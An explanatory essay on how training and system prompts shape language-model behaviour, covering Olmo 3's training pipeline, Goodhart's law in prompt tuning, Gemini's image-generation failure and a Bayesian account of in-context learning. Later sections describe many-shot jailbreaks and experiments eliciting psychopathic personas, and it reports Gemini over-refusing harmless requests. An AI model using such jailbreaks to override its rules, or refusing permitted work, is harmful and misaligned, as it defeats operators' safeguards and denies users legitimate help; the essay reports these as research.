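# Prompts and training as ways to specify how a language model behaves, and why instructions alone may not fix it

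## Where a deployed model's behaviour comes from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that deploy these models as chatbots, coding assistants and agents care about whether the models refuse dangerous requests, what tone they use and how long their responses are. Developers have two main ways to specify this behaviour. They can write instructions that the model receives with every question, or train the model until it behaves as intended without instructions. Most products combine the two, but the instructions can conflict with tendencies the model already has from training.

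A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The computation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. Researchers write the probability of token xₜ given all the earlier tokens as P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where θ stands for the weights. A prompt, meaning all the text a model receives before it answers, supplies the earlier tokens, and training sets the weights.

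### From raw text to an assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how one family of models came to behave as it does. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training. Olmo 3 is a year old and small by commercial standards, but it was trained in the usual stages.

The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, all random at the start. Pretraining ran it through about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. At every position the model predicts the next token, and the right answer is the token that came next in the source, so nobody has to label the data. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) makes the same point about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Training then adjusts the weights to increase the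 sum of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over the text, which *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives as the objective for modern language models. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A true next token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds −0.7 to the sum, while one it gave 0.01 adds −4.6.

The product of this stage is a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates why with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, stopped after a two-sentence answer. Reynolds and McDonell describe a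 base model's output as a distribution over the ways any person might continue the text, so it can include rambling like that on many web pages.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3's developers made one version, called Think, that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and another, called Instruct, that answers directly. An early step for Instruct was supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, in this case to about 2.15 million prompts. The objective is the same as in pretraining except that, as Lambert explains, it leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. Some of the example answers came from other models, and the team replaced those from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1. A little of this training changes a model's behaviour a lot. In an exercise that Lambert sets for readers,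 a base model with a billion weights rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles its formatting. After a few hundred updates, it gives concise answers to the same prompts and ends them cleanly.

Preference tuning came next, on about 260,000 prompts. Each prompt has two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to score them. If two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first is σ(a − b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty matters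 because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and its scores tend to stop matching them when the language model is optimised too hard to raise those scores, a case of Goodhart's law.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes an early success of this approach. In 2022, people preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT models to those of much larger base models guided only by a prompt. Unlike the models people prompt today, though, those base models had not been extensively trained to follow prompts.

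The Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the pairs of answers and needs no reward model. For many pairs, the "better" answer came from a large model and the "worse" one from a small model. The contrast between the answers produced the improvement. A 7-billion-weight development version had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Fine-tuning it on the better answers alone lowered the score to 64.5, while training it on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9.

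The last stage was reinforcement learning on automatic rewards. The model writes several answers to one prompt and a checker scores each one. For prompts with written constraints, an answer earns 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, another language model grades the answers. Training then makes each answer's tokens more or less likely according to the answer's reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If none pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

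The first 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went into the base model. Lambert disagrees with the view, encouraged by figures like these, that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability and that later training only picks a format for it. Base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning then score higher on a broad range of reasoning tests, and reinforcement learning's share of computing has been growing. Either way, all of these stages have shaped the weights by the time a developer writes a prompt.

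### The prompt as the model receives it

A language model processes a chat as a single sequence of tokens, which code called the chat template builds from the separate messages. As Lambert describes it, the template takes a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), puts special marker tokens around each one and joins them end to end. The system message comes first, followed by alternating user messages and model answers. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the token that closes the turn. When the user asks another question, the model processes the whole sequence again, including its previous answer.

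The developer or operator writes the system prompt, and users often never see it. Its name varies. In OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models, the "developer" message holds what people normally call the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in Anthropic's Claude apps opens with a system prompt. One published example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), runs to thousands of words on subjects including products, refusals, medical questions and tone. It includes a statement that Claude keeps its responses focused and brief.

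*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) attributes the system prompt's priority to training procedures that rank some instructions above others. The prompt's position and markers don't give it authority by themselves. In the paper's example, a system prompt forbids content about real public figures and a user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. A model trained to rank the system prompt above the user's request should refuse, whereas a base model would treat both only as text to continue.

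### One instruction, two routes

Suppose a developer wants answers under 50 words. An answer ends when the model produces the token that closes its turn, so that token has to become likely before the fiftieth word.

The quick way to get short answers is to put "answer in under 50 words" in the system prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the text on which each prediction depends (researchers call this conditioning), and only in conversations that include the instruction. How well the instruction works still depends on training. Ettinger and colleagues tested successive versions of the 32-billion-weight Think model on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows written constraints and was kept out of training by the developers. The benchmark was the same each time, so the differences in score came from the weights. The model scored 37 after training on example answers,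 34.4 after preference tuning, 47.6 after reinforcement learning and 68.1 after a further three weeks of reinforcement learning.

An instruction in a system prompt is easy to write. It adds tokens to every request, though providers can reduce the cost by storing the processed form of a repeated prompt. It can also be removed in one software update, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. The new model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be verbose, and the company addressed this through training, product changes and a line in the system prompt. The line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company found no harm in several weeks of internal testing and shipped the line on 16 April. It then investigated complaints about quality by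 deleting lines of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. It removed the line on 20 April. A 3% drop on one test is modest, and the company blames the line in combination with other prompt changes. Still, the problem was harder to notice than to fix, because the instruction was about length and the damage was to coding.

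A prompt can be read by anyone who has it, but often few people do. Neumann and colleagues report that most providers of the underlying models keep their system prompts confidential. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, but the software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that it omits further blocks added for particular tools and features. Even a complete prompt shows only what the developer asked for, and Neumann and colleagues warn policymakers that regulating the text does not guarantee the model's behaviour.

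The slow way is to make short answers a pattern in the training data, without including any instruction about length. A developer could collect example answers under 50 words, mark the shorter of two good answers as better, or give a reward of 1 to any answer within the limit. Training with any of these methods changes the model's weights, so it tends to give short answers even when nobody mentions length.

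Ettinger and colleagues' preference data unintentionally favoured longer answers, because language-model judges tend to prefer them and large models tend to write them. In about a fifth of the pairs from one source, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer, and models trained on such pairs often learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. The team therefore filtered its chat pairs to keep the difference within 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics tests, where long working helps. The developers still preferred it in informal trials, and after reinforcement learning the smaller, 7-billion-weight version performed better than the unfiltered alternative. For the Think model, they also tried rewarding length directly during reinforcement learning, but saw no useful gain.

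Training costs more than editing a prompt. Preference tuning for the large Think model took about 18 hours on 64 chips per run, which is at most about $2,300 at the team's price of $2 per chip-hour. Training on example answers took four trial runs, each using 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about $74,000. Someone also has to build the data and test the result. Undoing the change is harder than deleting a line from a prompt, because a developer must either go back to a saved copy of the weights and repeat every later stage, or train again in the opposite direction. For the first large Think model, the reinforcement learning that followed preference tuning took about five days.

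Nobody can find a word limit by reading Olmo 3's 32 billion weights, but an outsider can at least download its preference pairs and measure how long the responses are. Most open models are released as final weights without the training data. With a closed commercial model, an outsider can do little except try prompts and measure the outputs.

A third route, activation steering, changes the model's internal state while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. It adds a vector (a list of numbers) to that state, chosen to promote some behaviour such as brevity.

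In a deployed product, these influences act at the same time. Training left Opus 4.7 with a tendency to write at length, and its prompt then included an instruction to be brief. When the prompt and training conflict like this, how much does each affect the output?

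## Instructions as stand-ins for what is wanted

An instruction can miss the developer's aim even when the model follows it exactly. The line in Claude Code's prompt set word limits. Anthropic presumably wanted answers without padding and code as good as before, and a word count is only a measurable proxy for that.

Developers rely on another proxy when they check a prompt. They cannot read every conversation the model will have, so they test the prompt on a sample and edit it until the results look right. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found that people often evaluate prompts by this kind of trial and error. Developers keep editing the prompt to raise its score on the sample, which they use as a stand-in for the model's behaviour in use.

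### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart stated what is now called Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had been setting monetary targets, relying on statistical relationships that had held in the past. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalled that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This prompted his remark, which he meant as a humorous, throwaway line, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

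In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which go well beyond what Goodhart had in mind. They write G for the true goal and M for the measure that stands in for it. For a prompt writer, G is how well the model behaves across all its conversations, and M is its score on the test sample.

In the regressional variant, the score M equals the true quality G plus random error. Choosing the prompt with the highest score also favors prompts whose scores were raised by error, so the winner's true quality will predictably be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

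In the extremal variant, the measure M tracks the goal G under ordinary conditions but stops tracking it when selecting for high M leads to unusual conditions. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low at speeds above its design range. Similarly, a rule in a prompt may work for every conversation in the test sample but fail on conversations unlike them.

The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the measure directly. A teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. A prompt writer can likewise raise a test score by pasting the answers to the test conversations into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* that their system reached 95.3% accuracy when its prompt-rewriting software had access to the test examples and 73.4% when it did not. The word limit in Claude Code may be a milder case, since focused answers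 tend to be short but shortening an answer does not make it focused.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Users can exploit a prompt in a similar way. If the text forbids naming real public figures, a user who knows this can ask for an essay about an unnamed country singer turned pop star, and the answer will comply with the wording. (Rewards in training are proxies too, and there the model itself can end up exploiting them.)

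### The best of twenty prompts

Regressional error is easy to underestimate. Suppose a developer writes twenty versions of a system prompt, and the model complies with the policy in exactly 80% of conversations with each one. The developer tests each version on 50 conversations. The standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, so scores of 74% or 86% are not unusual.

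The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt should score about 80 + 1.87 × 5.7 ≈ 91%. (Counting in whole conversations gives a slightly lower figure, about 45 out of 50.) When the developer ships this prompt, its compliance in use is 80%, because it was never better than the other nineteen. A second test on 50 new conversations would probably have revealed this.

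Real prompts differ in their true rates, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the genuine share as s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates and e is the size of the independent error in each score. If s is 3 points in the example and e is still 5.7, the share is about 0.22. The winner then scores about 92% on average but has a true rate of about 83%, so testing appears to have gained 12 points when it has gained 3.

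Adding test conversations reduces the error slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. With 800 conversations per prompt instead of 50, the best of twenty equally good prompts would still score about 83%.

### Overfitting in automatic prompt optimisation

In automatic prompt optimisation, a language model proposes new wording for a prompt, and software scores it on a set of examples and keeps the higher-scoring versions. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which describes an early system of this kind called OPRO, reports that accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher on the tuning examples than on separate test examples. The resulting prompts still mostly did better than prompts written by people.

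Hu and Tang measured the gap more carefully by having open models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by type, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. When the software judged every rewrite on the same 16 examples, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen examples. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

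They found the same problem in the scores that GEPA, a widely studied prompt optimiser, uses to choose its prompts. The table shows gains in percentage points when GEPA chose prompts using only 16 examples.

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on GEPA's 16 examples | Gain on 600 unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question types, original prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Bank queries, original prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
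| School mathematics, original prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Question types, already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Bank queries, already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

When GEPA started from the original prompts and used 256 examples, its measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set did not detectably increase GEPA's real gains, perhaps because GEPA could try many more prompts with the same resources on the small one. The small test set distorted GEPA's measured gains much more than it reduced the real ones. For MIPROv2, another optimiser, the larger set did raise the real gain on question types, from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

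Most prompt rewrites after the first are harmful. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, and software that keeps whichever version scores higher will accept some of the rest by luck. In theory, if every rewrite were slightly harmful and each round used fresh examples, real performance would fall steadily even though every accepted change showed a gain. Their main runs, which reused the same examples, did not show this decline. On bank queries with 16 examples, the software's own score rose 12.5 points, while accuracy on unseen examples ended 0.6 points lower, which is within the noise.

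Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better final prompts. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 examples the software had never used worked better. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples that guided the choice of prompt and by 5.2 on unseen ones. They also counted how many individual answers the new prompts fixed or broke, which is closer to what a developer sees when reading conversations. On 49 questions about the legal rule against hearsay, a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed eight answers and broke nine. The number of correct answers fell by only one, but about a third of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Other edits did far more good than harm.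 For example, on a test of written constraints, a new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed twelve answers and broke two.

Optimised prompts often bring real gains, but smaller ones than the tuning scores suggest. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimiser chose prompts for a research agent using only 24 tasks. Those prompts raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about entirely different topics.

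A fresh test set shows whether a prompt's good score was luck, but only for conversations from the same source. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that grow longer as they collect narrow rules fitted to particular examples. Such a prompt can keep doing well on unseen examples of the same kind while getting worse on harder or slightly different tasks. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and anyone who patches a system prompt after each complaint runs the same risk.

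Prompt length also matters in theory. A longer prompt allows more possible wordings, which makes it more likely that one of them fits the test examples by luck. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that if the test examples far outnumber the tokens in the prompt, good performance on them will very probably carry over to new examples from the same source. If the two numbers are comparable, it may not. A 2,000-token system prompt checked on 50 conversations has far more tokens than test examples, so this guarantee does not cover it.

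That result covers any string of tokens, however odd, but people don't write prompts at random. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds that account for how predictable the prompt's text is to a language model. These bounds give meaningful guarantees even with little data, and using them to guide the optimiser produced prompts that generalised better. This should reassure a developer who writes a few plain sentences more than one who accepts whatever odd wording scores highest.

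### Google's image generator

In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini app's ability to make images of people, three weeks after launching it. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), the app outraged many people by producing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refusing to generate images of white people.

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting, where users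 should get exactly what they ask for. Separately, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan refers only to "tuning", so the fault could have been in written instructions, training or both. Either way, "show a range of people" is a proxy for depicting people sensibly. It works for dog walkers but fails for Vikings, so a test sample full of football players and dog walkers would not have revealed the problem.

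Failures like these can have two causes. In a wording failure, the specification doesn't capture the intent, so even a model that follows it perfectly does something unwanted. In a training failure, the model can work out what the developer means, but its training still makes a different output likely. Suppose a user asks for a poem that doesn't rhyme and gets rhyming quatrains. The request is clear, and if the same model can correctly point out the rhymes in a new conversation, it can recognize rhyme too, so rewording the request may not help much.

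The exceptions Google left out look like a wording failure, if "wording" includes any examples the company used for tuning. The refusals are harder to classify. Raghavan said the model mistook harmless prompts for sensitive ones, and either an overly broad rule or training that went too far could have caused that.

### Wishes, genies and language models

The distinction between wording and training failures also appears in an older argument about whether people can tell a powerful AI what they want. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main then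 explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre.

The owner could rule out explosions, but the trapped mother might then fall from a window and break her neck. Each added rule still allows other harmful outcomes, because people don't think to exclude plans that no human rescuer would consider. Yudkowsky attributes this to the amount of information in human values. He writes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because the shortest complete description of one person's judgements is finite but long.

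This is almost purely a wording failure, since the Outcome Pump does exactly what its owner specified. It is also an example of extremal Goodhart. Someone moving away from the centre of a burning building is usually escaping, but the Pump searches far beyond the usual outcomes. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing in which rescuers use doors and ladders, so it is unlikely to propose blowing up the building even if nobody has forbidden it. The essay is therefore weak evidence that everyday prompts need endless patches. It gives more reason to worry about systems that search hard for whatever scores highest.

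Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky also works, later gave the worry a different slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In a passage quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger argues that programmers have to give an AI its first goals before they fully understand human values. Their imperfect understanding continues to determine what the AI does long after it has become clever enough to see the mistake. Telling the early system to adopt better values when it is wiser doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers have to encode that instruction with the same imperfect understanding.

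In Bensinger's argument, a wording failure in the original goals leads to something close to a training failure, in which the system understands what people meant but acts on something else. He had hand-written goals in mind, which language models don't have. Their nearest equivalent is whatever behavior training has made likely, and a prompt comes only after training. If the analogy holds, a model that can explain an instruction correctly won't necessarily follow it.

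Barnett thinks that language models should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. In the post, Barnett argues that the researchers considered it hard both to specify a function that can tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can, and to get an AI to pursue what that function favours. Barnett does not accuse the researchers of expecting AIs to misunderstand people, or assume that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cared about human values.

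Barnett argues that by 2023 the specification problem looked much easier than MIRI had suggested. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Developers could soon ask a similar model whether an outcome was good and read its answer. As evidence that MIRI had expected worse, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so dramatically on a task like that.

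Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He made the same complaint about how people read the wishes essay in a note he added to it in May 2024. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, and an AI can learn to predict those values without sharing them. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim the post had explicitly disclaimed.

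Another reply in the same discussion compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others objected that a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and thinks more slowly than the AI, whereas a language model's knowledge of human values can be part of the system that acts. The objection is fair about knowledge, but the rhyming poem shows that a model can know something and still not act on it.

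Barnett seems to be right about wording failures. A user who asks a modern model for help with a burning building doesn't have to mention the gas main, so short instructions are far more useful than the Outcome Pump would suggest. Most of the replies concern training failures. They don't refute this narrower point, but they do count against a broader conclusion that good instructions are now enough.

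Some participants doubted that the line between predicting preferences and caring about them was clear. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences and about their guardrails, but asked whether more powerful systems would do so robustly, without competing aims, in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger optimisation. One result that would change Kovarik's mind is a language model that users cannot talk out of its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

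## How a prompt shifts the probabilities that training set

When a user asks for a poem that doesn't rhyme and gets rhyming quatrains, a tendency from training has outweighed a clear request. Many researchers describe this kind of conflict with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. On this account, training determines how likely each behaviour is before the model has read anything (the prior), and the prompt is evidence for some behaviours and against others. This gives rough estimates of how much text it takes to overturn a tendency, and implies that there are some behaviours that no prompt can produce.

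### A mixture of learned behaviours

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a language model as a mixture of behaviours learned in training. Write x for the prompt, y for the output and c for one behaviour, such as writing rhymed verse. The probability of an output is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x),

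where the sum runs over all the behaviours. The term p(y | c) is how likely the output is under behaviour c, and p(c | x) is the weight of that behaviour once the model has the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to p(x | c) p(c), which is how well the behaviour accounts for the prompt multiplied by its prior. Only the weights depend on the prompt. A prompt can make rhymed verse more or less likely, but it can't add a behaviour that the mixture lacks.

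In the poem example, suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the model's poems would normally rhyme, and that a request for unrhymed verse is 20 times as likely to come before an unrhymed poem as before a rhymed one. Unrhymed poems then get a weight of 0.05 × 20 = 1 and rhymed poems 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the chance of an unrhymed poem is 1 / 1.95, or about 51%. The request raises the chance about tenfold, but the user still gets rhymes almost half the time.

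*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network trained only to predict tokens would end up doing something like this. Suppose each training text comes from one of many sources, and the network isn't told which. The best possible predictor works out from the text so far which sources are plausible and averages their predictions, which is the mixture above. Any other predictor has a higher average loss, so reducing the loss during training pushes the network towards the mixture. The network doesn't have to store a list of priors or calculate the sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that training uses a lot of computation to find a good updating rule once, and the network then reuses that rule on every prompt.

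### Instructions before and after post-training

For a base model, an instruction is evidence about which kind of document, among those in its training data, it is continuing. Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3 the words "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. Its most common mistake was to continue with another French sentence. This is a reasonable prediction, because the passage to be translated might well be longer than one sentence. With another prompt, the model sometimes produced blanks or underscores, as if a student were supposed to fill in the answer.

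Reynolds and McDonell's remedy was to write prompts that fit only the wanted document. A line break after the French sentence helps, as does asking for a translation of "this French sentence". Labeling the two lines "French:" and "English:" and stopping after the second colon works better still, since almost the only thing that can follow is a translation. On Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, these labels alone scored 33.3 on a measure of overlap with human translations, while OpenAI's original prompt format scored 27.9 even with ten solved examples. Adding one solved example to the labels lowered their score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. (On a smaller version, the original format with ten examples did slightly better than the labels alone.) Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples often show GPT-3 which of its already learned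 tasks to perform, rather than teaching it a new one.

A prompt can turn a base model into a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an earlier project that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful answer. But the model also learned from plenty of rude, evasive and rambling dialogue on the web, and the prompt has to outweigh that influence each time.

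Post-training changes the prior instead. According to the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters that the assistant might be, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each training episode pairs an input with an output, and training on it raises the probability of characters who would have given that output and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. After many episodes in which the assistant does what it is asked, most of the probability is on characters who comply.

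To a base model, "answer in under 50 words" could come from an exam paper, a style guide or a forum argument about exam papers, and only some of these continue with a short answer. A post-trained model gives most of its probability to an assistant that has received an instruction and is about to follow it. The same five words therefore have a much larger effect, and most of the difference comes from the weights. (Marks and colleagues don't reduce all of post-training to choosing a character. It also teaches new skills, such as the exact syntax for calling Anthropic's software tools.)

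### How many examples it takes

The arithmetic is simplest with two alternatives, a behaviour c and its opposite c′. The odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of c′, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log odds after the prompt = log prior odds + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The last term is the evidence in the prompt. If the prompt contains N examples of the behaviour and each is independent evidence, this term grows in proportion to N. In practice, earlier studies had found that later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore write

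log odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. An S-shaped function converts the log odds back into a probability. A behaviour with a low prior therefore stays rare over the first examples, becomes common quite suddenly and then levels off. It reaches even odds when N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

If α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the evidence is the square root of the number of examples. A behaviour with a prior of 1% has log prior odds of −4.6, so it needs 4.6² ≈ 21 examples to reach even odds. If training raises the prior to 20%, the log prior odds are −1.39 and two examples are enough. The table adds a rarer behaviour and a stricter target. All the numbers are illustrative, and a real model would have its own α and γ.

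| Prior set by training | Examples needed for a 50% chance | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 85 | 148 |
| 1% | 21 | 57 |
| 20% | 2 | 19 |

In this example, training removes the need for most of the examples in the prompt, but a developer who wants the behaviour 95% of the time still needs 19 of them with a prior of 20%. The top row also matters when the developer wants to prevent the behaviour. Training that cuts its prior from 1% to 0.01% makes it a hundred times rarer in ordinary use, but someone trying to bring it out needs only about four times as many examples.

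Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. In these attacks, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests, which together become overwhelming evidence that this assistant agrees to everything. A system prompt that forbids such answers is evidence too, but only a limited amount. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about how a model's good and bad behaviour differ, a fixed aligning prompt gives only finite protection against adversarial text.

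Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on behaviours that training had made unlikely but that a model could easily produce. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets represent psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personalities, and the other two represent moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. A prompt contained up to 128 questions already answered in character, followed by a new one, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer the new one in character. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and later the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

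They also varied the strength of activation steering, which in their account changes the prior. Steering adds an amount to the log odds that depends on its strength and not on the prompt's text. For each model and personality, they fitted the formula's four parameters to 725 averages covering 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths.

The correlation between the formula's predictions and Llama-3.1-8B's actual probabilities on held-out data was 0.98, averaged over the five personalities, and the correlations for the other models were similar. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to reach even odds, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 for the three smaller models. Llama-3.1-70B took on the personalities after only a few examples, so its size did not make it more resistant to this kind of prompt.

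A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for a fit with four parameters, but it was measured on steering strengths left out of the fit, not on unseen prompt lengths. It therefore doesn't show that someone could predict a model's response to a hundred examples from its response to ten. Each data point is also an average over 100 random prompts, so the result is much less useful for predicting what one particular prompt will do. For traits that the models already tended to show, such as openness, the correlation fell to 0.87. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards chance.

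### Prompting a coin predictor

Nobody knows the prior or the ideal prediction for a real language model, so Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks on coin flips, where they could calculate both. Each training sequence was 100 flips of one coin, and they drew the coin's chance of heads at random between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor for such coins follows Laplace's rule. After h heads in n flips, the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after one flip that lands heads.

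The team then tried to adapt the trained networks to two new targets. One was a single coin with a 0.2 chance of heads. The other was an equal mixture, in which each sequence came either from a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads or from one with a 0.8 chance, and the network had to find out which. They tried three kinds of adaptation:

- A word-like prompt, which is a short run of flips placed before the sequence. The researchers tested every possible run of six.
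- A soft prompt, which is six vectors of tuned numbers in the same position. These numbers don't have to correspond to heads or tails.
- Weight tuning, in several versions, from adjusting only the input or output layer to adjusting every weight.

For the single coin, even the best six-flip prompt fell short of ideal predictions. The soft prompt matched the ideal over 50 flips, the length used for tuning, and was only slightly worse at 200. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well. The results were similar for a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

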